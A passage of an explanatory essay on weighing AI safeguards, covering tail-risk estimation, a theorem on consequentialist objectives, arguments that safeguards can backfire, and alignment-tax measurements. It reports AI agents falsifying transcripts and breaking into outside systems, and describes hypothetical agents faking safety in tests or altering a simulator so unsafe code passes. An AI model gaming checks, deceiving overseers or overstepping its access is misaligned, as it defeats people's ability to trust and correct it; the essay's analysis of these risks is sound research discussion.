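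Finally, a count of zero failures means only that nobody found one. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which emerged while the company was gathering transcripts for outside investigators. In the OpenAI case, the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, although only on a small scale.

### Estimating failures too rare to find

If failures are too rare to find by testing, researchers can try to work out their probability from the inside of the model. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains how this might work. (Tail risk is the chance of a rare and extreme event.) Suppose a detector classes an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 particular ways at once. Researchers might find a pattern of activity inside the model that produces each of the 20. If each pattern occurs for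 1 input in 100, and they occur independently, the chance of all 20 together is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

No feasible number of tests could measure a rate that low. But the estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the 20 patterns occur independently. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be 1 in 100.

A more general method follows probabilities through the network one layer at a time. Researchers first describe the possible inputs with a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. They work out how the first layer transforms it, replace the result with the Gaussian that has the same average and spread, and repeat this for every layer. This lets them estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes one. The real distributions aren't Gaussian, and the approximation could be poor at the extremes, where catastrophic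 outputs would be.

A rough estimate could still help detect a model that only pretends to be safe. Such a model would avoid causing harm when it thought it was in a test, but would occasionally mistake a test for real use. It should therefore produce catastrophic outputs at a much higher rate than a model with no harmful aims, even if both rates were too low to observe.

In the Alignment Research Center's experiments, these methods did no better than importance sampling, an established technique in which testers pick inputs that are more likely to cause failure and then correct for that selection. The researchers also did not know how to build a detector that would catch most catastrophic actions and still let a useful model work. Any estimate would apply only to the kinds of input the researchers had described.

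### A proof that some systems fail

Proving that a certain kind of system must fail is another way to get beyond the limits of testing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that always chooses whatever scores best on a fixed objective. The objective is consequentialist, meaning the score depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brings it about. It only approximates what the designer wants, because nobody can write down everything people care about.

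One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It scores well if there are few outages and if its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout, but the agent then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines, both measured by the designer's true preferences. The higher one is the value of the best agent that knows nothing about the world or those preferences, and so does little good or harm. The lower one is the value of a highly capable agent pursuing an objective unrelated to those preferences. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a chosen threshold, *v*, between the two. The main theorem is that an objective can avoid this only if it contains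 at least

(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*))]

bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here *b* is the lower baseline plus half a standard deviation. The quantity *a* is the probability that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most achievable outcome. If *a* is small, most safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible in practice, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

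Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, and the result depends heavily on them. If *a* is one in a billion, *v* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.001, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small by the standards of AI training data. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount because they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the objective would need millions or billions of such outcomes.

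The proof also relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent understands its environment and finds the best-scoring plan, and that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are achievable. It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help to predict the value of any other, so learning that people dislike one blackout would not help the agent predict how they would feel about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this last assumption by allowing groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but the values of different groups are still unrelated. The proof doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as training a model to imitate people.

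Under these assumptions, competence makes an agent dangerous. An agent that acts at random is safe, and a model that has lost the ability to program, like Lin's, could do little damage to a power grid. Safety tests passed by weaker models would therefore be poor evidence that a much stronger one is safe. The theorem doesn't provide a value for *p*, though, because it doesn't specify how capable an agent must be before it becomes dangerous or how closely real systems fit the assumptions.

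Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. Under a mild condition, an objective can contain arbitrarily little information and still make an agent better than the higher baseline, as long as the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving too far from an earlier version. The penalties that Lin tried did not prevent the collapse in coding ability, but stopping each run near its peak raised the larger model's final success rate from 11.8% to 22.2%.

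## Whether the safeguard lowers the risk

The value of a safeguard depends as much on *r*, the fraction of *p* that it removes, as on *p* itself. A developer's estimate of *r* can be just as uncertain, and *r* can be negative. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) tested safety interventions on groups of language models in 16 languages, and in some languages the interventions had the opposite of the intended effect.

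### Safeguards that fail when they matter most

Developers mostly test safeguards on mild failures, because those are the ones they can produce safely. A safeguard that works well on mild failures might work poorly on a severe failure by a more capable model. *r* would then be low in the cases where *p* is high.

Suppose a company thinks its new model is probably an easy case but gives a 10% chance (an invented figure) that it is a hard one.

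| | Chance of this case | *p* | *r* | *p* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| Hard case | 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 1.09% | 0.82 | 0.18% |

Multiplying the average *p* by the average *r* gives 0.89%, about five times the correct figure of 0.18%. If collapse would cost $1,000 billion, the safeguard is worth $1.8 billion, not $8.9 billion. The product is too high because the average *r* mostly reflects the easy case, while 92% of the danger comes from the hard case. The basic test should instead use an *r* of 0.18/1.09, or about 0.17.

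The average of *p* × *r* equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is negative when *p* tends to be high where *r* is low. If the safeguard made the hard case slightly worse, with an *r* of −0.1, the average *r* would still be 0.80, but the safeguard would raise the overall risk.

The link can also run the other way. A monitor that catches only blatant misbehaviour is most useful on a model that often misbehaves blatantly, so multiplying the averages would understate its value. For AI, there is more reason to expect the harmful link. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) warn in *AI Survival Stories* that old safety techniques may not carry over to more powerful systems. Kutasov and colleagues' training failed on separate audits, which is evidence that *r* can be lower outside the tested conditions, though not that it falls as failures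 become more severe.

### The Climb to Armageddon argument

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) go further in *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* They argue that safeguards can make the expected outcome worse even when they work as designed.

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from higher up might kill her, so it is better not to give her the chalk.

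The argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain Failure.** An AI safety failure will occur. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting Worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safeguards than without them.
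4. **Common Decency.** We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Under the premises, a higher fall is worse on average, but some high falls can turn out better than some low ones because there may be pillows on the ground in some places and spikes in others. In the basic test, failure happens with or without the safeguard, so *r* is zero and the safeguard's only effect is to increase the loss *L*.

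This argument counts against only some safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them capable of greater harm later, and locking a front door doesn't make burglars more powerful.

### Optimism, Mitigation and Holism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three responses. Optimists reject Certain Failure, the premise that AI systems will eventually fail, because they expect safety to stay ahead of the danger. Making failures rarer isn't enough, because a system that fails later will be more powerful when it does. Safety has to improve faster than the potential harm grows, and the paper gives three reasons to doubt that it will.

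- **Bottlenecking.** Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, such as programmers, regulators and shutdown switches, which limits how reliable it can be.
- **The Perfection Barrier.** Each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, much as hitting a bullseye a tenth the size of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target. Causing damage takes no such precision.
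- **Equilibrium Fluctuation.** Powerful AI could help to make AI safe, but even if safety and danger grow equally fast, danger will sometimes be temporarily ahead. The later this happens, the more harm it can do.

Mitigation targets Getting Worse by limiting the damage from a failure, as a net under a climber does. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same three obstacles apply to mitigation, and that undoing harm takes even more precision than preventing it.

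Mitigation can also change when failures happen. If the harm grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm. A failure that is equally likely to happen in year 5 or year 15 has the same average date, but does (25 + 225)/2, or 125 units of harm on average. Still, the paper accepts that some measures both prevent and soften a fall. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be worth providing.

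Holists accept that safeguards make the first failure worse but think this is the wrong thing to measure. Some hope that people will learn from a serious failure. Cappelen and colleagues, who compare safeguards to a climber's chalk, reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough fall would end climbing for good. Other Holists expect the benefits of AI to outweigh even a final catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative to rely on.

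Another Holist reply uses the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack larger. The paper answers that nobody can be this certain of a later AI catastrophe. Preventing small disasters might also bring the catastrophe forward, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding. But the example shows that a worse first failure need not mean more harm overall, and the paper concedes that such cases need careful weighing.

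### How well the premises hold

Certain Failure is hard to accept for a single model, which its developer will probably replace within a few years, but it is more plausible for AI as a whole. A constant 1% chance of failure each year adds up to 63% over a century and more than 99.99% over a thousand years. If the chance instead started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. The case for Certain Failure therefore depends largely on whether the yearly risk keeps falling or levels off, as Bottlenecking implies.

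If failure is only possible, a safeguard can prevent it as well as delay it. Suppose the safeguard removes a fraction *r* of the probability but makes any remaining failure *k* times as harmful. The expected loss changes from *pL* to (1 − *r*)*p* × *kL*, which is an improvement only if

*r* > 1 − 1/*k*

To lower the risk, a safeguard that doubles the harm of a failure must prevent more than half of failures, and one that makes the harm ten times worse must prevent more than 90%. If failure is certain even with the safeguard, the share of failures it prevents, *r*, is zero, and any increase in harm counts against it. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on both *r* and *k*, the factor by which the safeguard multiplies the harm, and nobody has measured *k*.

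Getting Worse is reasonable up to a point, but harm may have a maximum. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that if it does, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that might kill her. Above that height, chalk gives her more time alive without making the fall worse. So if AI systems could already cause the worst possible outcome, delaying failure would be beneficial.

Comparison is the most doubtful premise for many actual safeguards. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Cappelen and colleagues' paper pointed out that developers are rushing ahead even without promising safety methods. They are climbing without chalk, and one company's refusal to use it won't stop the others. Another reader objected that the main measure some safety advocates want is a pause in development, which would stop the climb. REX, the method that deletes hazardous experts from a model, is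 also unlike chalk because it removes a dangerous ability.

On the other side, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that as long as AI systems are safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful. A company may also accept slightly less control in exchange for a lot more power. This argument applies better to safeguards that make a model dependable enough to sell, such as training it to follow instructions, than to safeguards that restrict what it can do.

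Few people would dispute Common Decency here. Some moral philosophers reject it in special cases, such as keeping a promise that will do more harm than good, but these exceptions are of little help to a developer who expects a safeguard to cause deaths.

### Lost warnings

Safeguards might also do harm by preventing the smaller accidents that would persuade people to act. In an example from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody restricts AI research. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further development in time. The safeguard has a high *r* for the 2030 disaster and a negative *r* for the 2040 disaster.

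The historical evidence is mixed on whether accidents lead to bans. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident made reactors harder to build in the United States even though it injured nobody. Yet air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and neither has led to a general ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if a small change to the system would not have prevented it. But large accidents are the least likely to happen.

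Even a slightly higher chance of a ban could outweigh the deaths from the accident. Suppose the accident would kill 100,000 people, a later catastrophe has a 10% chance of killing 8 billion, and a ban would prevent it. Preventing the accident would then lead to more deaths on average if the accident would have raised the chance of a ban by more than 1 in 8,000. But an equally small chance that the accident would cause panic, or push countries to build military AI faster, could cancel out this benefit, and nobody can estimate effects that small. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves say that the harm from losing a warning is hard to estimate and that their argument doesn't show that any particular accident should be allowed to happen.

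Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose "accident leveraging", which means working to turn an accident or near-accident into support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be needed. They add that companies could explain away a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one might come too late. A dangerous system might also give no warning, behaving well until it was powerful enough to take control. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they want people to use accidents that happen, not to cause them, and that their proposal doesn't support allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense.

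Sterri and Skjelbred also note that preventing minor accidents teaches people how to prevent catastrophic ones, and that campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident will have little credibility when they use it to demand a ban.

An accident is useful as a warning only if people can interpret it. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* argues that they need to understand beforehand what such an event would mean. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed the whole crew. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven Apollo missions later sent to land on the Moon succeeded.

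There is now less reason to worry that no warnings will come. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* cites the uneven abilities of current models and the possibility of slow progress. The incidents of 2026 are further evidence, since AI agents broke into outside systems without causing a catastrophe. These incidents happened in tests with some safeguards switched off, so a developer can learn from testing a model without those safeguards and still release it with them. But the tests reached real companies, so getting warnings this way is also dangerous.

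### Safety work that speeds up capability

Work on safety can also make AI more capable. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. This method teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it also makes them more useful. Developers earn more money from more useful models to train the next generation, and the models can help with AI research.

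Safety research can also lead to discoveries that make AI more capable. Researchers who increased how much text a model can handle at once wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental discoveries matter much overall, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. They expect alignment work to be very beneficial on the whole if institutions manage the side effects.

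Faster progress leaves less time to make each generation of models safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers replace models twice as quickly, safety researchers can use each model for only half as long. Researchers then finish less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Most of the resulting harm would come from later models, so a company that estimates *r* only for the model it is about to release will miss most of the harm.

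Some safety work has little effect on general capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) cites earlier results in which researchers improved anomaly detection, the ability to notice unusual inputs or behaviour, without substantially increasing capability. It recommends measuring a method's effect on both safety and general capability. Without both measurements, a developer can mistake a more capable model for a better safeguard. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that companies can present advances in capability as safety progress by reporting safety scores that rise with capability anyway. It calls for safety tests whose results don't depend on how capable the model is.

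The evidence therefore shows that spillover happens and that its size varies between methods. It doesn't show how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of safety work, which is the figure a developer would need to adjust *r*.

### Taking more risk because of protection

People who feel protected may take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. In the best-known example, a 1975 study, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that riskier driving had offset virtually all of the benefit of American car safety rules, including those on seat belts. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) cites a worse outcome, in which crash rates rose after new drivers learned to handle skids, possibly because the training made them overconfident.

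A review published in 2000, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises, found the effect in only some settings. It depended on whether people could see the safety measure, how well they thought it worked, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they had. AI developers seem to meet all four conditions, since they install the safeguard, measure how well it works, profit from stronger models and decide what to release. Ordinary users often can't see a training safeguard, so they have less reason to respond to it.

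If risk is proportional to use, a safeguard that halves the risk of each use has an *r* of 0.5 when use stays the same. If people respond by using the model twice as much, *r* falls to zero, and if they use it three times as much, *r* is −0.5.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) explores a similar effect among competing AI companies. As Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains, a safety breakthrough lets a company build a more powerful system at the same level of risk. Companies that want to beat their rivals may go further and accept more risk, which can cancel the whole benefit. But a safeguard does reduce risk at a company that already pushes performance as far as it practically can, because that company has little room to push further. Small safety improvements may therefore help most at the least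 cautious companies, if those companies adopt them. Total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

Other work on competition suggests the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the economists Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms facing a shared risk of disaster and found that low risk sustains a perpetual race, while high risk rules one out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's previous choices. These are models and a laboratory game, so they show how companies might behave, not how much actual safeguards have changed their behaviour.

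A safeguard could also raise the risk by making a dangerous release profitable, which Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing a model and would have to pay $50 billion if it collapsed, although the total harm would be $1,000 billion. Without a safeguard, the chance of collapse is 30%, so the company expects to pay $15 billion and does not release the model. With a safeguard, the chance falls to 10%, so the company expects to pay only $5 billion and releases it. The expected harm to the world is then $100 billion. The safeguard cuts the risk of a release by two-thirds, but it raises the overall probability of collapse from zero to 10%.

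*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* applies similar reasoning to research. If company leaders would delay a release over the problems they can see, then solving those problems brings the release forward while the hidden ones remain. This assumes that leaders would wait, which is doubtful when rivals are close behind. If they would release the model anyway, the safeguard still helps prevent the failures it targets. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, which would let a regulator block even a profitable release if its risks were greater than society is willing to accept.

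## The alignment tax: what safeguards cost

Much of an AI safeguard's cost, *C*, is the alignment tax, also called the safety tax. This is the extra cost of an aligned or safe system compared with the best unsafe alternative. It includes money, lost time and lost performance.

### Where the idea comes from

The earliest use of "alignment tax" recorded in Wiktionary is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that reliably tries to do what its user wants and having one that is as competent as possible. The tax is the gap between the two, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

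Yudkowsky's version of the alignment tax concerned time. Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time* compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned AI, while the other cuts every corner. It proposes that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. The careful project would therefore take at least three years if the careless one took two, and at least twelve if it took ten.

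LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system does not reduce its performance, so there is no reason to release an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so people must choose between an unsafe system and none. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between. Christiano suggested getting developers to accept the tax and finding methods that reduce it.

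### Three kinds of tax

The alignment researcher Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

- **Performance taxes** are losses of ability compared with an unaligned model.
- **Development taxes** are the effort and money that go into aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate its answers.
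- **Time-to-deployment taxes** are the days or months between having a trained model and having one that is aligned enough to release.

Leike's figures for the last two come from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Leike roughly guesses that this work cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. It took about nine months the first time, but OpenAI could later do similar work in three months with the data and code already in place.

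Researchers mostly measure the performance tax, because it needs only a set of standard tests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

tax = benchmark score before safety training − benchmark score after

This formula omits the other two kinds of tax and the cost of running a safeguard. A filter that checks every answer doesn't change the model's own score, so its tax under this formula would be zero even if the filter made the service much more expensive to run.

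Benchmark points also have no price. Leike suggests measuring the loss as the extra computing power the aligned model needs to get back to the old score. If it has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the extra computing is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which also counts the first attempt.) A company can convert this percentage into dollars and include it in *C*. But the conversion fails if the model has lost an ability completely, because more attempts won't bring it back.

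### What safety training does to performance

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's training.

More recent measurements concern reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one called s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. In one set of examples, DirectRefusal, the model thinks briefly, always in the same words, and refuses. In the other, SafeChain, it reasons at length before responding. They then measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

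| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the model had gained from learning to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. On eight specialised chips, training took only 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain. DirectRefusal therefore had a lower development tax but a much higher performance tax.

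A larger alignment tax doesn't always bring more safety. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO, on SafeChain, its score on the science test fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, DeepSeek32B, lost only 1 point, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, which therefore resembled its own reasoning.

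These experiments deliberately used a simple recipe, with safety training as a separate last step. They show how large the tax can be, but it might be much smaller for a developer that mixes safety examples with other training.

An average across tasks can also hide large differences between them. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports eight training runs in which a model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. On average, it lost 0.55 points on an extraction task, 3.52 on a task involving the data format JSON, and 30.16 on a routing task. A company whose customers only needed extraction would hardly notice the loss, while one that sold a routing service might no longer have a usable product.

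### Costs that benchmarks miss

Ordinary benchmarks seldom contain questions that sound dangerous, so they rarely trigger a model's safety training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) took harmless questions that sound dangerous, translated them from English into five other languages, and gave them to four large open models. They also gave the questions to a copy of each model from which they had removed the internal pattern that produces refusals. Another AI model then judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The "safety cost" is the share of comparisons in which the altered copy's answer was judged more helpful.

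This share does not measure loss directly, because even two equally good models would each win some of the comparisons. Comparing languages is more informative. Speakers of other languages generally lost more than English speakers, especially with Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3. In many cases they also got less protection, so the same safeguard had both a higher *C* and a lower *r* for them.

Qwen3 was an exception in that its alignment tax was highest for English speakers. Its safety training often didn't take effect in other languages, so its answers in those languages were more helpful but more dangerous. Yoon and colleagues checked this by training two small Qwen3 models that differed only in whether their training included English safety examples. The version without safety examples won 57.9% of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6% in the other languages tested. A low alignment tax can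 therefore mean that a safeguard isn't working.

Refusals explained most of the safety-trained model's disadvantage on the hardest set of questions, but the two versions refused at nearly the same rate on the other two sets. On those sets, the safety-trained model's answers were less complete and had less practical detail. A developer who counted only refusals would miss this loss. The comparison depends on the judge, which agreed with native speakers in 88% to 93% of the cases where both named a winner. Removing the refusal pattern may also have changed the models in other small ways.

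### Attempts to remove the tax

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss and notes that methods for reducing it have still left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. Measuring both fits the evidence better because the size of the loss varies so much with the method.

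One simple way to reduce the alignment tax is to average the parameters of the safety-trained model with those of the original. Sun and colleagues tried this on a Qwen model that they had trained on 10,000 safety examples. The training had raised its score for resisting harmful requests from 44.8 to 90.5 and lowered its score for following instructions from 64.3 to 57.3. Averaging raised the instruction-following score to 61.7 but lowered the safety score to 66.7, which erased about half of the safety gain.

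Sun and colleagues' own method works during training, when each step moves the model's parameters in some direction. The researchers use a few hundred general examples to estimate which directions affect general abilities, remove the part of every safety step that points in those directions, and repeat the estimate as the model changes. The resulting model scored 63.0 on instruction following and 87.4 on safety, so most of that loss disappeared and most of the safety remained. The model still lost about 8 points on a test with deliberately misleading wording. Training also took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49 minutes, so the method partly replaces a performance tax with a development tax.

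Other researchers protect reasoning more directly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards behaviour that can be checked automatically.

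A developer can also start earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns from a large collection of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The resulting model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On scenarios that none of the documents covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

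After the same later training, the model with the documents averaged 45% on seven ability tests, and the one without them averaged 49%. Instruction-following didn't change, but the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning was 55% instead of 66%. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining lowered the average by about 2 points instead of 4 and kept most of the benefit.

Each full training run used about 20,000 hours of time on an advanced chip. Tice and colleagues therefore could not repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance, and part of a 2-point loss could be noise. The models were also small and the scenarios were simple multiple-choice questions, so the fall from 45% to 9% can't serve as an estimate of *r* for a commercial model.

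### A safeguard that became cheaper

The cost of a safeguard can fall a long way, as it has for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that read a conversation and block it if it would help someone make weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what isn't.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to produce answers by 23.7% and the share of conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version needs about 1% extra computing and has a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it calls an 87% drop.

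Most of the saving comes from running a larger, more compute-intensive classifier on only about 5.5% of traffic. A very simple classifier called a probe screens every conversation and selects which traffic to send on. The probe adds almost no compute because it reads internal signals that Claude already produces while writing an answer.

The drop in added computing is well supported, although the two percentages are measured against different models. The 23.7% was relative to the computing needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 1% is relative to Claude Opus 4, a larger model, which makes any fixed amount of added computing look smaller. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also compared the systems directly and found that the new one needs only 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation. 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's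 1%.

The refusal figures are much less comparable. The 0.38 is the percentage-point increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. That system also covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. It ran in the background, and some of the queries it flagged may have been dangerous.

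Cunningham and colleagues give a better comparison in the same paper. The previous generation refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the final design's rate of 0.050% is a drop of about a third, not 87%. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more computing than the final one.

The new system was also harder to defeat in testing, so the reduction in *C* did not come from weaker protection. It lowers the break-even probability in the same proportion, and is a reason not to treat the first measured value of *C* for a safeguard as permanent. The reduction took a year of research, though, and neither percentage includes that development cost.

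### Can the tax be negative?

Safety training sometimes makes a model more useful. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so by this measure the performance tax was strongly negative. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions is hard to use, even if it is very capable.

Some alignment researchers hope to find more methods like this, because even a company that would refuse to pay for safety would adopt a method that made its models better. Competition would then encourage companies to use the safeguard instead of discouraging them.

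One objection is that comparing InstructGPT with raw GPT-3 miscounts the cost of safeguards. InstructGPT's training taught the model both to be helpful and to avoid harm, and a company that cared only about profit would still teach it to be helpful. The best unsafe alternative to a safe assistant is therefore an assistant trained only to be helpful. Compared with that, refusing some requests probably makes the product slightly worse, so the alignment tax is small but positive.

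The objection holds under the basic test, because *p* is estimated on the assumption that the company will do any training it has commercial reasons to do. The gain in usefulness from that training therefore can't count as a negative *C*, and its effect on safety can't count towards *r*.

The cost of a safeguard also includes what else the money could have bought. If a safety method raises a model's abilities by 2 points and the same budget spent on ordinary training would have raised them by 5, the company has given up 3 points. The tax is truly negative only if the safety method is the best available way to improve the model. In that case the company should adopt it whatever the value of *p*. The credit for any reduction in risk would then belong to the research that produced the method, if nobody would otherwise have found it.

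### Confining the tax to the riskiest tasks

A very expensive safeguard might be affordable if the developer used it only where a mistake could be catastrophic. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* gives the example of a safeguard that makes an action 100 times as expensive but applies to only 0.1% of actions. The total cost rises by

0.001 × (100 − 1) = 0.099

or about 10%. The expensive treatment could be a more heavily vetted model, or extra checks while the model works. Companies already limit access to their bank accounts to a few trusted employees, and they could route the most dangerous AI tasks through a few trusted systems in the same way.

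The saving depends on identifying those tasks precisely. If the developer had to treat 1% of actions to be sure of including the dangerous 0.1%, the cost would rise by 99% instead of 10%. Missed tasks also limit the benefit. If the treated actions account for 80% of the total risk, *r* can't exceed 0.8 even if the safeguard works perfectly on them.

Constitutional Classifiers show that sorting can work for conversations about a few known dangers. Sorting an AI agent's tasks is harder. In the cybersecurity exercises where Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic believed that the models had no internet access, so a system that sorted tasks by expected danger might have given those exercises only light safeguards.

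A safeguard built into a model's training is harder to confine to dangerous work, because it affects every answer the model gives. The developer would have to maintain a second model for that work. This may be practical inside an AI company, where the safer model doesn't have to attract customers. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise its cost to only 11% of that model's development cost.

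### Small for society, large for one company

Leike thinks that in a competitive market a company might be unable to accept even a 10% performance tax, because customers can easily switch to another model. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and more people adopted those competitors. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the limits may not have been the reason.

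A safeguard can cost a company more than it costs society. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services a year. A safeguard costs $100 million a year to run and makes the product slightly less convenient, so 5% of customers move to a rival. The company loses $500 million in sales, including $300 million in profit, so its total cost is $400 million. But the rival gains roughly the profit the company loses, so the cost to society is only about $100 million, plus some inconvenience.

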